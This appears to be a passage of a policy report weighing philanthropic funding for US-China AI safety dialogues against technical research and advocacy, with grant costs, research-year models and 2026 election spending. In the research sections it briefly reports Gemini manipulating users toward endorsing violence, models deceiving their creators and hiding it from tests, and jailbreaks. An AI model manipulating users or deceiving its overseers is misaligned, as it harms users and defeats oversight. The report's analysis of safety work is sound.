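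In the most reasonable version of hits-based giving, funders accept failure only at the last step. A dialogue may have a 1 per cent chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe, but a good organiser should have about an 80 per cent chance of getting participants to brief officials. If three dialogues in a row lead to no briefings, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a good organiser would see this less than 1 per cent of the time. The funder can then stop paying for the series without knowing whether it might have helped prevent a catastrophe.

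## Comparison with paying for technical research

A funder who gives up on a dialogue could spend the money on technical AI safety research instead. Founders Pledge, which paid for several AI dialogues in 2025, made three grants for such research in early 2026.

### What the price of a dialogue buys

The three grants fund *evaluations*, which are tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. The sums and promises come from Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

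| Recipient | Amount | Promised output |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force to run manipulation tests and give the Office measurements it can act on |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | Eval Cards, a public dashboard for comparing test results |

The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable models. It was due to get binding powers on 2 August 2026, so FAR.AI and Apart were working to a deadline. EvalEval, a group of about 400 members, works on how test results are reported. Testers often don't record the conditions of a test, so the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. The group had already designed a common format for results, which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, adopted.

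Together the three grants cost $763,000, a little more than one IDAIS dialogue at the estimated $674,000. About three-quarters of the money came from the same Founders Pledge fund that pays for dialogues, and other donors gave the rest. None of the five grants that Founders Pledge announced for frontier AI in those six months went to a dialogue. Six months is too short to show that Founders Pledge has lost interest in dialogues, especially as the European deadline gave it a reason to pay for tests first.

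An extra $500,000 also matters more to some recipients than to others. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), so $500,000 would add less than 2 per cent. It would add almost a fifth to all the disclosed grants for the Safe AI Forum and its dialogues. Founders Pledge argues that the testers needed money before August. That may be right if donors had restricted FAR.AI's other funds to other work.

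Bigger funders usually pay for research by the project. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research, another *Request for Proposals*, offered about $40 million in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It set no rate for a year of a researcher's work, but it capped overheads at 10 per cent of direct costs, so at least $272,000 of a $300,000 grant would go on direct costs such as salaries and computing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers small projects up to $300,000 for one or two years.

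Two papers are better guides to what a researcher costs. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, assumes $500,000 for one year of a talented scientist's work and $250,000 for five years of a PhD student's. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. The table shows how many years of work a funder could buy at these prices for the cost of the hypothetical thirty-person meeting.

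| Researcher | Price per year | Years for $208,000 (event only) | Years for $658,000 (with organisers' salaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student | $50,000 | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| Experienced safety researcher, paid by the hour | $300,000 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Talented scientist | $500,000 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

These prices are probably rising. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* encourages grantees to budget more for computing and for salaries that can compete for top talent. In 2026 the funder approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant would pay for about 237 dialogues, far more than the world's eminent computer scientists could attend.

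### The case for paying for research first

A funder can inspect a piece of research, such as FAR.AI's earlier work on manipulation. Its researchers found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request when they made it directly. After they disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI, but a sceptic with access to the models could repeat the test, which isn't possible with a dinner conversation at a convening in Venice.

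An agreement is also of little use without methods for complying with it and checking compliance. Suppose the United States and China accepted the Beijing red line against AI systems that deceive their creators. Developers would need a way to train models that don't deceive, and inspectors would need a test that detects deception even when a model tries to hide it. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that developers had failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications, and that it was "far from confident" that any existing technique would still work on systems much more capable than people. Without such methods, each government would have to trust the other to comply, and a cautious government wouldn't sign.

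The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections. The IDAIS scientists seem to accept that agreements depend on verification, since they called for research on it at their Venice meeting.

Research can also help when governments don't agree. A company can adopt a better training method on its own, just as Google adopted its manipulation tests, whereas a dialogue between rivals achieves little until someone on each side acts.

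This argument is strong when the method doesn't exist yet. It is much weaker for screening synthetic DNA orders or setting up an incident line between governments, because people already know roughly how to do both but the decision to do them is still missing.

### Papers that nobody has to read

Counting papers doesn't show a funder whether research has reduced risk, much as counting the famous names under a consensus statement doesn't show whether the statement has. Apart Research runs short research contests called hackathons. It says 45 of them have produced 485 research reports, and it also reports 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at other organisations. These figures help a funder judge whether Apart is busy and whether its trainees find work, but not whether any AI system is less dangerous.

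The change at Google is better evidence because a model's behaviour improved. But the improvement is on the topics Google tested, and it is hard to say how much harm the old version would have done.

Publishing research also can't make rivals adopt it. Chinese and American laboratories can read each other's safety papers the day they appear and change nothing. This matters most when a safety method slows a model down or delays its release, because a company that adopts it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Methods that customers want, such as protection against hackers, will spread without diplomacy.

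Founders Pledge dealt with this problem by choosing research that a regulator was waiting for. The EU AI Office can act against American and Chinese companies that want to sell in Europe. It has much less power over models that companies use only inside their own laboratories in California or Hangzhou, and those models may be the most dangerous.

Published methods do spread to some extent, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks suggest. But running a test is much easier than delaying a product because of the result. Funders should prefer research if they think developers would behave well once they knew how, and give more weight to dialogues if they think developers already know enough but won't slow down unless others do.

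Technical research also has more potential backers than convenings do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the research fund described in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The British government's Alignment Project had £27 million when it chose its first 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AI companies' money would be awkward for a US-China dialogue. A philanthropist's grant for research is therefore more likely than a grant for a convening to replace money that somebody else would have given.

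### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published models that measure the benefits of meetings, training and research salaries in one unit, the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as *adversarial robustness*, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The modellers adjust other work relative to this standard, counting a professor as ten scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one.

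For each participant in a programme, they multiply these factors and add up the result over 60 years:

**QARYs = type of researcher × ability × sum over time of (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)**

The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it, so the unit is an attempt at counterfactual impact.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
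|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop at a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

By this estimate, the workshop does about 19 times as much good per dollar as the grant to the scientist. The modellers assume that the scientist has ten times the average ability and that the grant moves him from an irrelevant subject to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. One year of his work is therefore worth 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, which the discounts reduce to 84.

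The workshop's figure takes four steps:

1. The modellers begin with the number of participants, which works out at about 570. They assume for the moment that each will spend 1 per cent of a 60-year career on relevant work, or 0.6 of a year. That makes 340 QARYs.
2. They weight people by job. Many participants are professors, so the total rises to 710.
3. They replace the 1 per cent with practitioners' guesses about how far the workshop shifts people's research, which raises the total to 5,200.
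4. They allow for lower productivity at some ages, for people who leave AI, and for research being worth 20 per cent less with each year of delay. This brings the total down to 360.

The result is more than 0.6 of a research year per participant, and the modellers counted anyone who had sat through a single complete presentation as a participant. It is hard to believe that one talk affects the average listener that much. If the workshop shifted people's research by a twentieth as much as the modellers assumed, it would be no better than funding the scientist. The modellers acknowledge that asking practitioners was "not a robust method" for estimating this shift, and call their assumptions "first-pass guesses". The Center for AI Safety was also assessing its own programmes.

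The comparison is also unfair to the scientist because it counts the workshop's effects over whole careers but the scientist's benefit only until the grant ends. If he stayed with the subject, he would produce up to about five times as many QARYs at the same 20 per cent discount.

A funder might still use QARYs to evaluate a dialogue. At the scientist's rate, $658,000 buys about 111 QARYs. Suppose thirty professors of average ability attend, and each then moves 1 per cent of their research from irrelevant subjects to the scientist's subject. Each would contribute 10 × 0.01 × 10 = 1 QARY a year, so together they would produce 111 QARYs in six years, after the 20 per cent discount. The dialogue would then match the scientist's output, even though the change in each professor's research would be too small for anyone to notice.

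That calculation shows how much the method favours meetings, but it is only weak support for IDAIS. The best-known IDAIS participants were already working on safety, so they have little other research to move into it. The $110,000 workshop also differed greatly from a dialogue, since about $100,000 of the money was for prizes and the organisers didn't have to fly anyone across the world. Most importantly, QARYs measure only research. If a dialogue led to a treaty, the politicians' work on the treaty would add nothing to the score.

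The estimates date from July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting. At the discount rate they use, a research year that began in July 2026 was worth only about half as much as one that began in July 2023. The unit, a year of research labour, is also dated, because in 2023 it meant a year of a person's time.

### When AI agents do the research

Chen and colleagues had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to break its rules. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the result with the others. The teams worked for up to 48 hours.

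The researchers scored each method on several benchmarks by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on even one benchmark. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

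Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost $128 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, not counting processors. One human idea cost up to $1,200. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' best result was the luckiest of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

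These gains depend on a good test already existing. Much of safety research has none, so a person has to judge which idea is worth a year's work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) checked whether models can make this judgement, using 92 pairs of research proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

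A newer benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (2026), reports a similar result on a larger scale. Agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. These fell well short of matching what those fields published in 2026. The agents were better at finding a field's directions than at choosing concrete approaches. Both benchmarks measure agreement with human researchers, who may be wrong.

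Cheap agents make research a better buy, but by less than their hourly price suggests. Suppose a project costs $300,000 and agents can do half of it at $4 an hour instead of $150. That half now costs $4,000, and the whole project costs $154,000. Further price cuts could save at most another $4,000, because people still have to do the other $150,000 of work. A funder gets about twice as much research for the money, so a dialogue needs about twice the chance of success than it did before to match research in expected value.

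The gain to a philanthropist may be smaller still. AI companies own the best agents and want their products to flatter and deceive less, so they have good reason to pay for this work themselves. Philanthropists can do more by funding work on faults that nobody can measure yet, though they still need to pay human researchers to do it.

Agents might also make it easier for rivals to adopt safety methods. Chen and colleagues ran a dozen agents for a week on each of two larger Chinese models, one from Zhipu AI and one from Alibaba, and reduced all ten faults together. This did not require either company to attend a dialogue, and the code is public. The companies still have to want a fix, but one that takes a few days of computing is much easier to accept than one that takes a year of scarce researchers' time.

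Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because agents get quick feedback on capability while the most serious faults may show up only after days of work. If they are right, governments may need to slow the fastest developers so that safety research can catch up. Funders cannot arrange such a slowdown between rivals through research grants.

Baig and colleagues also found that, before discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time. After they had talked in pairs, agreement was 68 per cent among the preferences they held with strong confidence. Part of the increase comes from dropping the uncertain answers, but some of the disagreements were simple misreadings, which a conversation can clear up in minutes.

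### Where research and dialogues need each other

Singapore's government brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to write the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. This convening produced a shared research agenda, which is useful to a funder only if somebody then does the research. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* cites the Consensus as an example of how smaller countries have made AI safer. The foundation's call for applications, which closed in October 2026 and offered about $10 million, was open to both researchers and conveners, so its assessors had to compare them directly.

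The two kinds of grant help each other most when a result requires both a method and an agreement. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that researchers will find a reliable way to verify a limit on AI training, and a 2 per cent chance that the two governments will be willing to accept one. If the chances are independent, the chance of a verified limit is:

0.5 × 0.02 = 1 per cent

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a method and a 2 per cent chance of willingness to use it, which multiply to a 1 per cent chance of both. Raising the chance of a method by one percentage point brings the combined chance to 1.02 per cent. Raising the chance of willingness by one point brings it to 1.5 per cent, a gain 25 times as large. If the two starting chances were reversed, research would have the same advantage. A funder should therefore ask which of the two is less likely and how much it would cost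 to change. Raising willingness in Beijing and Washington by a percentage point could easily cost more than 25 times as much as raising the chance of a method by the same amount through research.

Rivals may also need to design the method together before either will trust it. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss, let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft had to use standard sensors, and the observed country could inspect them before they flew. Even an excellent American camera would have been useless if the Russians suspected it recorded more than the treaty allowed. Rivals could be just as suspicious of a test of AI models. Bucknall and colleagues warn that either side could hide a back door in software they build together, so the partners would have to be able to check each other's code.

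Much research, such as work on a better defence against jailbreaks, doesn't need a dialogue. A dialogue that gives two governments someone to call in a crisis doesn't need new research either. In such cases, a grant for one just leaves less money for the other.

Where dialogue and technical research fit together, a funder could set aside $300,000 for a researcher from each country to work jointly on a question that the dialogue identifies. The funder would spend the money only if the dialogue produced a question worth studying. If the project went ahead, the funder would get a paper or a working test to inspect, and would learn whether the two sides can work together after the meeting.

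## Comparison with paying for policy advocacy

Advocates try to get governments to adopt particular laws or policies by meeting legislators' staff, helping draft bills, placing articles in newspapers and organising letters from voters. Founders Pledge regards dialogues as a form of advocacy that works in several countries at once. It argues that a session costing $100,000 to $300,000 "compares favorably" with research projects, roundtables and op-eds, which try to reach "the very same people" less directly.

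### Who gets the message

Founders Pledge knows what dialogues cost because it has paid for several, but it gives no prices for the alternatives. Its claim also depends on dialogues and advocates reaching the same officials, which is only partly true.

| Decision-maker | Route through a US-China dialogue | Route through advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese minister | A Chinese participant who advises the government | Almost none for a foreign funder |
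| American security official | A participant, often a former colleague | Papers, roundtables and op-eds |
| Member of the US Congress | An occasional briefing | Meetings with staff, letters from voters |
| American state legislator | Practically none | Help with drafting a bill and finding votes |

The claim is most convincing for American security officials. A former official who took part in US-China talks on AI and biology told the news site DefenseScoop that people like him can debrief their old colleagues over a beer, which is more direct than writing an op-ed. But the first American laws on AI safety came from state legislatures, and a dialogue with Chinese scientists is an indirect way to reach a California state senator.

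For Congress, the record of one advocacy group allows a rough price. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted the government to license the most powerful AI systems, counted 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It had about ten employees. If each cost $100,000 a year, the figure assumed earlier for the Safe AI Forum, the price of a meeting was:

(10 × $100,000 × 2) ÷ 406 = about $4,900

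A dialogue that costs $658,000, including the organisers' salaries, would have to lead to 134 briefings to match that price of about $4,900 each. With thirty participants, each would have to give four or five. A briefing for a senior official may well be worth more than a meeting with a junior aide, but then the reason to fund the dialogue is that it reaches better-placed people, not that it costs less.

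Foreign funders have hardly any policy advocacy to pay for in China, so they have little to compare a dialogue with. A dialogue there may still be worth its price, but funders have to judge that by what it could achieve.

### Two advocacy grants

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge made two grants for advocacy and coordination. Together they were worth $401,600, about 60 per cent of the estimated cost of one IDAIS dialogue.

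Founders Pledge gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank, $100,000 for opinion polls, a newsroom, and messaging coordinated with other groups. It wants the think tank to defend Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, because political support for the institute has weakened. The newsroom had already placed stories in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*, and on BBC radio. The think tank has also worked directly with senior British officials for years, so for the price of the cheapest dialogue session, Founders Pledge could support people who already knew the officials they wanted to persuade.

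The press coverage is easier to check than its effect. If the institute still exists in 2028, the newsroom's coverage may have saved it, or the government may never have intended to close it.

The other grant, $301,600, went to Future Matters, a non-profit in Berlin that runs coordination groups for roughly 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. When Anthropic released Mythos, dozens of organisations worked out their responses separately, and some of their public statements contradicted each other. Future Matters is supposed to prevent this, at a cost of about $2,300 per organisation. It took over two of its groups from organisations that could no longer run them. This suggests that people in the field want the service, but it isn't evidence that the service changes policy.

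This second grant supports advocacy, but it also funds a convening, because Founders Pledge is paying for chosen people to talk regularly. The participants are allies, so the organiser doesn't need to fly them to Venice to win their trust.

Founders Pledge also writes that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond "whatever the politics". It cites an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which directs the government to test advanced models for hacking ability before release. If governments will act anyway, people who argue that they should act make little difference, whether they do it at a dialogue or in a newspaper. A funder should then prefer people who can improve the details, such as what the tests must cover.

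### The advocates' case

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed in 2025 for lack of money. His *An Activist View of AI Governance* (Green-Lowe, 2025) summarises seven essays on why funders should pay for more advocacy. He argues that good ideas for governing AI have almost no chance against political opposition and inertia unless people promote them. He describes many existing proposals as "orphaned", because nobody has worked them out in detail or championed them among politicians.

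He counted about 203 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 56 full-time advocates. He thinks there should be more advocates than researchers, because researchers help mostly by making advocates more effective. He compares a researcher to a surveyor, who is very useful to a thousand builders but would be a poor use of one member of a two-person crew.

In a simple model, progress on laws is proportional to the number of advocates multiplied by the number of researchers. With 56 advocates and 203 researchers, one more advocate raises progress by 1.8 per cent, while one more researcher raises it by 0.5 per cent.

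The model assumes that a new advocate is as good as the existing ones, which some funders doubt. A weak paper goes unread, but a clumsy advocate can make AI safety a partisan cause or help pass a bad law. Green-Lowe also left conference organisers out of his count, so the count doesn't show whether a convener is worth more or less than an advocate.

Green-Lowe blames the shortage of advocates partly on the funders' staff, who are mostly researchers by background, and partly on their informal procedures. In later comments, he wrote that donors eventually told him other organisations were more cost-effective, but couldn't or wouldn't say which effects they meant or how they measured them. He added that he would probably have accepted a specific complaint, such as the name of someone his group had offended.

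Green-Lowe was trying to save his own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, when he began the essays, and people who knew the group have said that it hired too quickly. Funders may have turned it down without objecting to advocacy itself. But his complaint about unexplained decisions is hard to dismiss, since Open Philanthropy explained its $1,167,513 grant to the Safe AI Forum in one sentence. If a funder doesn't publish its criteria, nobody can check why it favours dialogues over advocacy, or the reverse.

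Michael Dickens, who donates his own money and publishes his reasoning, argues differently. In 2024 he compared a donation to research with a vote, which matters only if it breaks a tie. His median guess was that making advanced AI safe would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. If so, another $10,000 for research will almost certainly not decide the outcome. He was very uncertain about both numbers, so he built a model that allowed for a wide range. In the model, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it was more than a thousand times as cost-effective, but the advantage disappeared if researchers had close to an even chance of succeeding without government help.

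Dickens said that he had made up the inputs and had chosen policy before he built the model. The comparison with voting is still useful, and it also applies to dialogues. If the US and China are far from an agreement, one more meeting is as unlikely to be decisive as one more vote in a landslide.

A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) was more confident that governments should halt the development of the most advanced AI, but he didn't expect them to do it. He called campaigning for a halt the "least-bad plan" and decided to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress. He had found fairly good evidence that large nationwide protests work, but no good evidence on small ones. In principle he preferred political advocacy to protest, but he found advocacy harder to evaluate and less in need of money.

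Other advocates think their own side is too polite. The campaign group ControlAI approaches lawmakers directly about the risk of human extinction. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026), written by the person who devised ControlAI's strategy, argues that most politicians have never heard the basic case. Alfour thinks policy groups act as though politicians have heard it and need careful persuasion, and so worry too much about looking respectable. On this view, a funder needs people who will deliver a blunt message to hundreds of lawmakers' offices, and a meeting of thirty eminent scientists is an expensive way to do that.

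### Laws that stop at the border

American law can't bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. Founders Pledge makes this point about biological weapons, noting that if one country requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, a terrorist can order from a company in another. It adds that acting alone can backfire, since a country that stockpiles defences against germ warfare may frighten a rival into starting a weapons programme.

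Companies can also threaten to leave. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might withdraw from Europe. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) recounts this episode and concludes that governments have to regulate together. But Altman backed down after a European commissioner challenged the threat, so a large market can evidently resist such threats from a company that wants to sell there.

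Advocates can reply that a domestic law can influence a rival without binding it. In the earlier example of two governments deciding how carefully to test AI, each got 10 if both tested carefully and 6 if it rushed. If American law requires careful testing, China can count on getting 10 by testing carefully too, so it has no reason to rush. The law would reassure Beijing more than a scientist's signature would, because breaking or repealing the law would be public and difficult.

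If the payoff for rushing while the other side tests is 12, the higher figure, China does better by rushing, and the American law has made that choice easier. Funders who believe the higher figure need an agreement that binds both countries, and so need some way to talk to China, while those who believe the lower figure can spend the money on advocacy in Washington. Dickens thought in 2024 that China seemed less interested in a race than the United States, though he called his judgement amateurish.

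Even he needs foreign governments, because the halt he wants would have to be global, and he admits that he doesn't know how to bring that about. He hopes that separate rules in the United States, China and the EU would make a treaty easier. A dialogue could help governments reach that treaty, but they would have little to build on if none of them had rules of its own.

### An institution founded by philanthropists

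Harris and Deb propose a third use for the money. Philanthropists would found an Interim International AI Institution without waiting for governments to agree on one. Its experts would develop good practice, publish what they learned and help governments make their rules compatible. If it worked, the founders could eventually hand it over to the United Nations.

Their main precedent is Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, who promised the UN $1 billion in 1997 while the American government was withholding its dues. The gift created the United Nations Foundation, which has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars more. They also cite the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the United States.

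But Turner and Gates gave to bodies that governments had already set up and joined. A new institution would have no member states, and officials could ignore it as easily as they ignore a think tank. Harris and Deb accept that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical" and that the founders would need checks on their power. Chinese officials would probably raise the same objection more bluntly.

The proposal also dates from September 2024, when Harris and Deb wrote that no intergovernmental body played a role in governing AI. The UN has since begun a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An interim institution could still work faster than the UN, but its founders would now have to explain why governments need both.

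Funders probably have the money for a permanent institution. Harris and Deb estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. But a permanent institution would need funding every year, while a funder can stop paying for dialogues after any meeting.

### Money in elections

The largest sums in AI policy now go to elections through *super PACs*. These American political committees may raise and spend unlimited amounts on candidates as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates.

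Leading the Future, the biggest AI influence network, wants national AI rules in place of state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). A rival network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's non-profit arm in February 2026, as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports.

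The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of this was spent supporting or opposing Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores had written one of the first state laws on AI safety. That sum is nearly eight times all the disclosed grants to the Safe AI Forum and its dialogues.

Leading the Future's network spent $37.3 million on 239 efforts to help or harm candidates, according to the spending tracker at Citation Needed, a newsletter. The average was about $156,000 per effort, which would pay for one session of dialogue.

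Bores lost, but the industry's victory didn't last. Sledge reports that AI super PACs then largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the campaign against regulation.

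Public First can't take much of the credit. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some of the important results to voters' anger about data centres, which no super PAC had to pay for. That anger also may not help with catastrophic risk, because a new member of Congress who promised to stop a data centre can keep that promise without doing anything about the rules on testing models.

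Philanthropists have little hope of outspending AI companies in elections. Most of the money on both sides comes from people who are already rich from AI or hope to be, so another $658,000, the cost of an entire dialogue, would add little to the total.

### Who won California's law

Advocates can point to laws they helped pass, which organisers of dialogues can't yet do. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the advocacy group Encode was one of its official sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help to draft a bill and find votes for it. Encode counts the law among its achievements, and Dickens thinks the group has a good record of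 political action.

The year before, many of the same people had backed a tougher bill by Wiener, SB 1047. The legislature passed it and Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for recommendations, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their report. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and several large companies were already publishing the kind of safety policies it required.

The sponsors probably deserve some credit for the bill's existence, since lawmakers might otherwise not have acted on the academics' report. They deserve less credit for its contents, because their stronger version failed and the one that passed was close to what the governor's own advisers recommended and some companies already did. Letters between the sponsors and Wiener's office could show whether particular clauses came from the advocates.

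An organiser of dialogues could also claim some credit, but the case looks weak. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the academics who led the governor's group, had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice a few weeks before his appointment. But he was a former justice of California's supreme court with a long interest in AI, so Newsom had good reason to choose him anyway. The Venice statement also called for developers to prove that their most capable models were safe before deploying them, which SB 53 doesn't require.

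Credit for stopping a law is even harder to divide. PauseAI US organised letters in May 2025 against a plan to forbid states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress rejected limits on state AI laws twice that year, which NOTUS, a Washington news site, attributes to opposition from both parties. In the first case, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from a larger bill. Given that margin, the letters may have helped a little, but the Senate would have removed the plan without them.

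### An elusive craft

Founders Pledge thinks that checking whether an organiser really knows important people takes the same "elusive craft" as evaluating advocacy, a phrase from a 2011 article by the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt. They argued that politics is too unpredictable for a funder to judge advocates by whether they followed a plan. An opponent can outmanoeuvre a good campaign, a scandal can make a poor one succeed, and opponents can learn to counter a tactic that worked before. They advised funders to judge the advocates themselves over several years, by their reputation and ability to adapt, and to rely on well-informed people more than on any formula.

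The Bores race fits their description. His supporters lost the seat, but the fight may have helped persuade the industry to stay out of close races in the autumn. A funder who judged the campaign on primary night could reach the opposite conclusion from one who judged it in November.

Simple scores can mislead. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI companies copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. It had spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost. An advocacy group can similarly improve its record by endorsing bills that are sure to pass.

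Advocacy leaves more evidence than a confidential dialogue. Bills have published drafts, legislators vote in public, and opponents readily point out advocates' false claims, whereas nobody has much reason to contradict an organiser who reports that a private dinner went well. But an effective campaign for a bad law is worse than a wasted grant. Mowshowitz, who sees the highest value in groups that influence the policies of governments or AI companies, warns donors to decide for themselves whether a group is pushing for a good policy.

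### Money that can't move

A funder who decides that advocacy is better may still be unable to pay for it. American law divides organisations by what they may do:

| Type of organisation | Lobbying for laws | Election campaigns | Tax deduction for donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, such as the Safe AI Forum | Within limits | Forbidden | Yes |
| Private foundation | In effect forbidden | Forbidden | Yes |
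| Social welfare group, such as Public First Action | Unlimited | Allowed if it isn't the main activity | No |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | No |

A charity can choose to have its lobbying limited by a fixed scale, which starts at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 it spends and 15 per cent of the next $500,000. A charity that spends $1 million a year can use up to $175,000 of it for lobbying. Explaining a danger to officials doesn't count as lobbying unless the charity takes a position on a particular law, so most briefings after a dialogue don't count towards the limit. A private foundation can't pay for lobbying directly, but it can give general support to a charity that lobbies.

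Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund and can't use it for political groups, so he assessed them separately. Federal law also bars foreigners who don't live permanently in the United States from spending on its elections. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, can fund a dialogue but presumably not a super PAC. When money can't go to politics, the opportunity cost of a dialogue is the best charity the donor could have funded instead, even if the donor would rather have backed a candidate.

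Donors set some of the limits on how their money is used. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First's non-profit arm from using the company's gift in elections, although Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

A convener has a further reason to avoid campaigns. The scientists at IDAIS already ask governments for general measures, such as safety checks on developers. But if the Safe AI Forum lobbied for a particular bill in Congress, the bill's opponents would have a reason to refuse its briefings, and Chinese participants might wonder whether they were lending their names to one side of an American argument. The Forum could lose access that took years to build, which would be a much greater loss than the $175,000 it might legally spend on lobbying.

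Funders can pay separate organisations for convening and advocacy, but this only partly protects the convener. Founders Pledge warns that Chinese officials may suspect an influence operation if a project's Western funders have previously paid for work on security. A foundation that supports hard-line China policies in Washington could find it harder to recruit Chinese participants for its own dialogue.
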